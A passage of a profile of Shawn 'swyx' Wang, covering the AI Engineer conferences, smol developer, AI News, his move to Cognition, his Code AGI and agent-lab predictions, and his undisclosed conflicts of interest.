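| World's Fair, 2024 | not given | more than 100 | Neo4j |
| World's Fair, 2025 | 3,000 | about 300 | Wang, to RedMonk |
| World's Fair, 2026 | more than 6,000 | 300 | AI Engineer |

The 2026 figures come from AI Engineer (2026), which also advertised 29 tracks. Snappr News' *AI engineers told 'the model alone is no longer the product'* (2026), a report from the opening day, gives the same three numbers without a source. The venue's listing, Moscone Center's *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026* (2026), gives the same attendance but lists 250 speakers. Claims about the exhibition are even less consistent. Wang said in *6 Things to Know about AIE World's Fair 2026* (2026) that it would be about four times as big as the year before, while the event's website put it at three times. Still, the growth in attendance from 500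 to several thousand in three years is far too big to be a counting error.

Sponsors and exhibitors pay for a good part of this. Microsoft was the main sponsor for the third year running, and more than 100 companies exhibited, according to AI Engineer (2026). The organisers don't appear to publish what sponsors pay, but Wang has said that his company spent $200,000 a year on event and sponsor management software alone.

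He chooses the subjects himself. In Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026), a podcast recorded after the London conference that spring, he said people could see what he thinks from the list of tracks and speakers. That gives him influence over which products programmers hear about, while some of the companies that make those products pay him. He has disclosed at least one of these payments. When he praised the approach of Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI products, he told RedMonk that the company had sponsored his track on the subject. He had also tried to start an independent review service for AI tools, but closed it because the reviewers brought their own biases and he thought the results were unfair to the companies.

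The audience has also changed. "Not a single PhD in sight", Wang wrote approvingly in 2023. By 2026 he had added poster sessions, tracks on data quality and the later stages of model training, and a partnership that brought some papers from an academic conference to his own. He had also reserved a floor of Moscone West, about half of the space for smaller sessions, for executives and managers. It included a lounge for people who used around a billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a month.

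AI Engineer also claims that 1.5 million "unique engineers" watch its YouTube channel every month. YouTube can estimate how many people watch, but not how many of them are engineers. Wang says the organisation now holds about one conference a quarter. It held events in London, Melbourne, Miami and Singapore, and announced partner events for 2027 in cities including Paris, Shanghai and Tokyo.

### Builders, doomers and biosafety

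Wang ended the 2023 essay by siding with builders in the argument over AI risk. He cited a complaint by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, that most public discussion of AI was "hysterical fear and paranoia", and that there was a profession of safety experts and risk researchers "paid to be doomers" but no equivalent role for builders. Wang also dismissed "unserious accelerationists" who, he said, spent their days on Twitter describing a distant utopia without doing anything to bring it about. He liked builders because he saw them as both optimistic and practical, and he promised that AI engineers would "tame and ride Shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction whose name programmers jokingly use for language models.

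The safety researchers' answer was already public. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make these models possible, left Google to speak freely about their dangers. Later that month he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, and nobody was paying them to be doomers. In any case, salary is a poor guide to whether someone is right, and judging by it would cast more doubt on AI engineers earning $900,000 than on the safety researchers.

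Wang's own premises also cast doubt on the promise to tame the monster. He argued that the makers of these models don't fully know what the models can do, which is one of the main reasons safety researchers worry about them. An engineer who uses a model through an API can restrict what a product does with it, but can't inspect its internals or change how its maker trained it.

Later in 2023, swyx published his raw notes for a conference talk as *Software 3.0 and the AI Engineer Landscape* (2023). He put "Xrisk, Regulation, Law" (xrisk is existential risk) under "What to rule out", and ethics and security under "consider". The "rule out" list comes just after a list of opportunities for AI engineers and also includes the rivalry between Google, OpenAI and Meta, so he was probably telling developers what to ignore at work rather than denying that the risk exists.

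That year he told Kim's audience to expect a long march towards machines that replace "human brain work". He asked what their organisations would do if one API call gave them the collective intelligence of every living person, and said people weren't prepared to think about this but should start.

In 2025 Wang told RedMonk that engineers would eventually build an AI research scientist that improved itself better than people could, and that this would lead to systems "beyond our comprehension". Many safety researchers fear this prospect, but he described it without much alarm. He added that people already couldn't really interpret the numbers inside a model. In the same interview he was impatient with conference panels about when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

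In the spring of 2026, on the podcast recorded after the London conference, Wang described a dinner at which Mike Krieger of Anthropic and the other guests said what they feared most from AI. Wang chose biosafety. When the others seemed surprised that someone at home might make a virus capable of killing half of humanity, he told them to read the laboratories' risk reports. Krieger thought computer security was the bigger problem. Wang later attributed this view to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had so far given only to selected companies.

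Wang thought Anthropic had overdone the marketing of Mythos, and he wasn't convinced that restricting access to it would work. He estimated that about 40 companies with some 10,000 employees each had access, so as many as 400,000 people might be able to reach the model, and he said there were "bad actors in there."

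## Smol AI and the move to Cognition

In May 2023, about seven weeks before his essay on the AI engineer, Wang released smol developer, an open-source program that turned a written description of an app into code. It quickly became popular, and he later described it as an early version of what Cognition went on to build.

### From a description to a codebase

According to the project's instructions, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, a user typed a request for an app, such as a tic-tac-toe game for the web. A language model first wrote a plan covering everything that had to be consistent across the app's files. It then listed the files and wrote each one separately, using the request and the plan. Because no file depended on another being finished, the program could generate them all at once.

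The plan was meant to keep the files consistent. If one file draws a button named "restart" and another waits for a click on "reset", the game doesn't work, even though each file looks fine on its own. Wang's test project, a Chrome extension that summarised web pages, had many such links between files, and one invented name could break the whole program. When the plan missed a link, he put the exact name in his request. He said this felt dirty at first, but it worked.

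A developer could correct the plan before the model wrote any code. The developer then ran the app, pasted any error messages into the request and generated the code again, which took two to four minutes with GPT-4. Wang's list of future work included automatically running the code and finding the errors, which Devin, Cognition's coding agent, does.

Wang soon lost confidence in the project. In *Cognition*, the 2025 post announcing his move, he recalls that a week later the same agent, on the same endpoints (the addresses where an API receives requests), could no longer do what he had tested it for. He doesn't explain why. The model's maker may have changed the model, or his first attempts may have been lucky, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The project continued, though, and its last code change came in April 2024. Its rewritten version used a June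 2023 release of GPT-4 by default.

### AI News and SPADE

Wang founded Smol AI the same year. The freeCodeCamp Podcast's *#90 Shawn "Swyx" Wang* reports that he raised $3 million in a pre-seed round, a startup's earliest funding. The company published small tools for logging and evaluating prompts, but its GitHub page shows that work on them stopped in early 2024.

Its lasting product was AI News, a weekday digest of what people in AI are discussing on Discord, Reddit and Twitter. Wang says language models do 99% of the curation. He built the digest for himself, and by June 2025 he said it had more than 70,000 readers.

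That month, Wang (2025), in *Designing AI-Intensive Applications*, a conference talk, used the digest to introduce a pattern he calls SPADE: synchronise, plan and parallelise, analyse, deliver, evaluate. It is for applications that make thousands of calls to a model for one purpose. Suppose AI News collects 10,000 messages in a day:

1. **Synchronise:** scripts copy the messages from each site.
2. **Plan and parallelise:** the program divides them into, say, 100 batches and sends all the batches to a model at once.
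3. **Analyse:** the model summarises each batch, then summarises the summaries until one digest remains.
4. **Deliver:** the program formats the digest and emails it.
5. **Evaluate:** a model or a person judges the result.

Repeated summarising makes so much material manageable, but it also carries mistakes forward. If a batch summary states a rumour as fact, the later steps have only that summary to work from. Evaluation comes last in SPADE, so it can improve the next issue but can't correct one already sent. For AI News, however, Wang described formatting the digest and then evaluating it, which leaves room for a check before sending.

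Wang used to call AI News an agent. Soumith Chintala, who led the machine-learning library PyTorch, told him he loved reading it but it wasn't an agent. Wang eventually agreed, because its steps are fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own. He concluded that the label mattered less than how much valuable output a system produces for each piece of human input. He put the ratio of input to output at one to one for ChatGPT and one to 10,000 for research agents that write long reports. These figures aren't measurements, and the ratio leaves open who decides which output is valuable.

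### The deal

In September 2025, Cognition, which had bought the AI code editor Windsurf two months earlier, announced more than $400 million in funding at a valuation of $10.2 billion. The same day, Wang announced that he and most of Smol AI were joining the company. He kept the Smol AI domain, the existing code and AI News. Latent Space and the conferences were not part of the deal, and he did not disclose a price.

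By April 2026, he was describing himself as an adviser to Cognition. According to AI Engineer, his work there has included evaluating coding agents and Codemaps, a tool for understanding a codebase. By October, the smol.ai domain was newly in use for file storage, which Smol advertised by comparing its prices with those of Google Drive and Dropbox.

Wang's two accounts of the deal differ in tone. In the announcement, he regretted not believing in smol developer, which he thought could have become something like Devin if he'd had the skills and faith, and he promised not to repeat the mistake. In his retrospective seven months later, he listed Smol among the decade's disappointments because it was folded into Cognition "rather than finding a direction I had conviction in". Both accounts can be true, since he was convinced about coding agents and about Cognition but had never found the same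 conviction about what his own company should do.

He may also have been too hard on himself. An agent that stopped working after a week was a good reason to doubt the models of 2023. Cognition's founders kept going with models that weren't ready either, but they needed money and engineers as well as faith, because they had to strip out and rebuild parts of Devin as better models arrived.

### Code AGI

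Wang's first reason for joining Cognition was his prediction that Code AGI, his term for AI that can do software work in general, would take 20% of the time needed to reach full AGI and capture 80% of the value.

He gives two reasons why code should come early. A computer can run and test code, so a model can learn from many attempts without a person marking each one. The people building coding agents are also programmers, so they can use each version to build the next and fix whatever annoys them. He concedes that a sales agent might help sell itself, but says only software agents improve their own product in this way.

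The numbers 20 and 80 come from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes often produce four-fifths of the results, and not from either reason. Wang doesn't say what date he is measuring from. If it is the date of his announcement and Code AGI took two years, full AGI would take ten and arrive in 2035. Someone who expected full AGI within three years would have needed to expect Code AGI by about April 2026. The ratio therefore depends on full AGI being far away, and he gives no argument for that.

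The 80% figure is harder to believe. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, estimates that the world spends at least $2.7 trillion a year on programmers, based on 27 million developers at $100,000 each. If replacing all of that work were worth 80% of AGI's value, replacing all other jobs would add only $675 billion. Wang's partial answer is that cheaper programming would lead people to build software that nobody can afford now. In April 2026 he went further and predicted that coding agents would spend the year "breaking containment", doing other kinds of work by writing programs for it. But an AI that could do everybody's job this way would be hard to distinguish from full AGI.

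Coding agents have improved a lot since he joined Cognition. Turing Post cites a January 2025 review in The Register that put Devin's success rate on loosely defined tasks at about 15%. Cole Murray, who built OpenInspect, an open-source system for running such agents, dates the improvement to December 2025. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, he says the models released around then could turn a good enough specification into a finished pull request (a proposed change ready for review) with very little friction. Devin's share of the commits (saved code changes) in its own repositories rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March.

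That rise supports Wang's point about builders using their own tools, though a commit can be a one-line fix, so the count doesn't show how much of the difficult work Devin did. The episode's notes also warn that merging agents' code automatically, without review, breaks down after about two weeks. Devin is still selling well. Cognition (2026) reported in December that Citi had given it to 14,000 engineers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30%. Agents now do much of the programming, but Turing Post found that open-ended product work and ambiguous design decisions still needed careful preparation by people.

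AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics, another field where a computer can check the answer. This supports Wang's view that AI advances fastest where its work can be checked, but it also suggests that code is less of a special case. If general models are reaching the top of several fields at once, full AGI may follow Code AGI much sooner than he assumed.

### Agent labs and model labs

Wang also thought that, relative to expectations, "agent labs" would be better places to work than "model labs" over the following decade. A model lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, mainly develops and sells models. An agent lab sells an agent first and trains its own models later, if at all.

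His fullest case is in Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis*, from November 2025. Cursor, an AI code editor, started by adapting an existing editor and trained its own model only after two years of learning what its users needed. An agent lab can use whichever company's model is best for a task. Once it has enough customer data, it can further train a freely available model for its own field. It can also charge $2,000 a month or a fee for each result, because customers compare the price with an employee's wages rather than with a $20 chatbot subscription.

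He also thought model labs would be distracted, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 28% of its computing power to run models for customers and staff, and most of the rest for research. But 28% of OpenAI's computing power could still be far more than an agent lab can afford, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could compete.

In September 2025, Wang admitted that he had no great answer to "what if OpenAI does this?" But he thought model labs would neglect the many connections a big company needs between an agent and its existing software. Two months later, his "bear case" was that the agent teams inside model labs might become important enough for the labs to build separate models for them.

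By April 2026, Wang was telling Latent Space's listeners that coding was a top priority at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He put annual revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code at $2.5 billion, guessed $2 billion for OpenAI's coding business, and expected the market to remain two big players with a tail of smaller ones. In May, he conceded in the headline of an AI News issue, *All Model Labs Are Now Agent Labs* (swyx, 2026), that model labs and agent labs had converged.

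Cognition grew anyway. In the table, run-rate revenue means recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The first revenue figure is the sum of Devin's revenue in June 2025 and Windsurf's when Cognition bought it, both as reported by Turing Post. The figures for May and September 2026 come from Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and Dina (2026), *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*.

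| Funding round | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | about $155 million | about 66 |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | about 53 |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | more than $1.4 billion | about 56 |

Wang had guessed that he was joining at about 50 times sales. That is lower than the multiple in the first row, but revenue had grown over the summer. Investors have paid a similar multiple since, so the valuation has risen because revenue has grown. Turing Post cautions that run-rate revenue isn't profit and that Cognition doesn't publish how much of it comes from Devin.

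This is strong evidence that an agent lab can thrive while OpenAI competes with it. But Wang claimed that agent labs would do relatively better, and in April he himself contrasted the praise for Cognition and Cursor with "the sheer liftoff" of Anthropic and OpenAI. His most useful observation may be that large companies seem to want a dedicated partner that isn't a model lab. That demand could support a very large business even if model labs keep most of the market.

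### What he changed his mind about

In the same April interview, Jacob Effron, host of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, asked Wang what he had changed his mind about in the past year. Wang named open models, which anyone can download and run. A year earlier, he had heard from the head of Braintrust that open models had 5% of the market and that their share was falling. He now thought it was rising, though he gave no new figure and noted that heavy discounts distorted the usage data.

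That changed his view of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. He had doubted that anyone could build a business selling it, but now expected it to work. He had also underestimated coding and faster chips. He had once thought doubling a model's speed was unimportant, but now thought that every tenfold increase led people to use models differently. He had also considered a theory that models would stop growing at about two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, but said it was proving wrong.

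His new views on open models and chips favour companies he has ties to. He had advised Fireworks, which he named in the interview as one of the companies doing very well from open models. He has invested in MatX, an AI chip designer, and told Effron that its success was "very rewarding".

### Conflicts of interest

Wang covered coding agents as an editor, and at Cognition he was going to help a company that makes them tell its story better. When he joined, he promised to "ferociously defend the neutrality and independence" of Latent Space and AI Engineer, and acknowledged that the deal was quite a bit bigger than his earlier advisory work. In the same post, he wrote that gaps in how people told Cognition's story were holding back its recruiting, sales and product, and that fixing them would help.

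Turing Post thought Cognition wanted Wang because many programmers distrusted Devin but trusted him. It argued that his reputation would help the company even if he kept his jobs separate. Its founder, Ksenia Se, has shared a stage with him at an AI Engineer event, so she isn't a complete outsider, but the argument doesn't depend on her word.

Wang liked Devin before he joined Cognition, the company that makes it. In April 2024, when critics were calling Devin's launch video staged, he told people to ignore anyone who hadn't used Devin. He also called it slow, expensive, bad at design and clumsy with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, but he still considered it the best coding agent he had seen.

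The clearest test of his pledge came around the time of the May 2026 funding round, when he interviewed Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan on Latent Space. The written introduction said that investors had wanted far more of the round than was available, but didn't mention that Wang had a stake in the company. Wang did say "we were afraid" to release the figures on Devin's commits, which hinted at his role. Still, the interview was more than an advertisement. His other guest, Murray, had given away a rival system and said its main pieces were easy to copy, and Wang asked Yan what Cognition was selling.

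He was more open in the interview with Effron about a month earlier. Effron mentioned his role, and Wang said he was "involved in cognition" before he argued that users freely chose Cognition's and Cursor's in-house models.

Swyx's fullest disclosure is *Advising & investing*, a page on his website that lists Temporal and Cognition as his largest shareholdings but doesn't give their size. He promises that companies in his portfolio aren't guaranteed a place in Latent Space or at AI Engineer. He admits that knowing them well can make him more likely to feature them, but says he features them only if they fit and won't "sell out" to raise the value of his shares.

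Wang decides what fits, so readers can't check whether he keeps that promise. The temptation has also grown, because Cognition's valuation has risen more than sevenfold since he made the original pledge. Podcast listeners are unlikely to look for a portfolio page on his personal site. One sentence about his shares at the start of an interview would tell them what they need to know.
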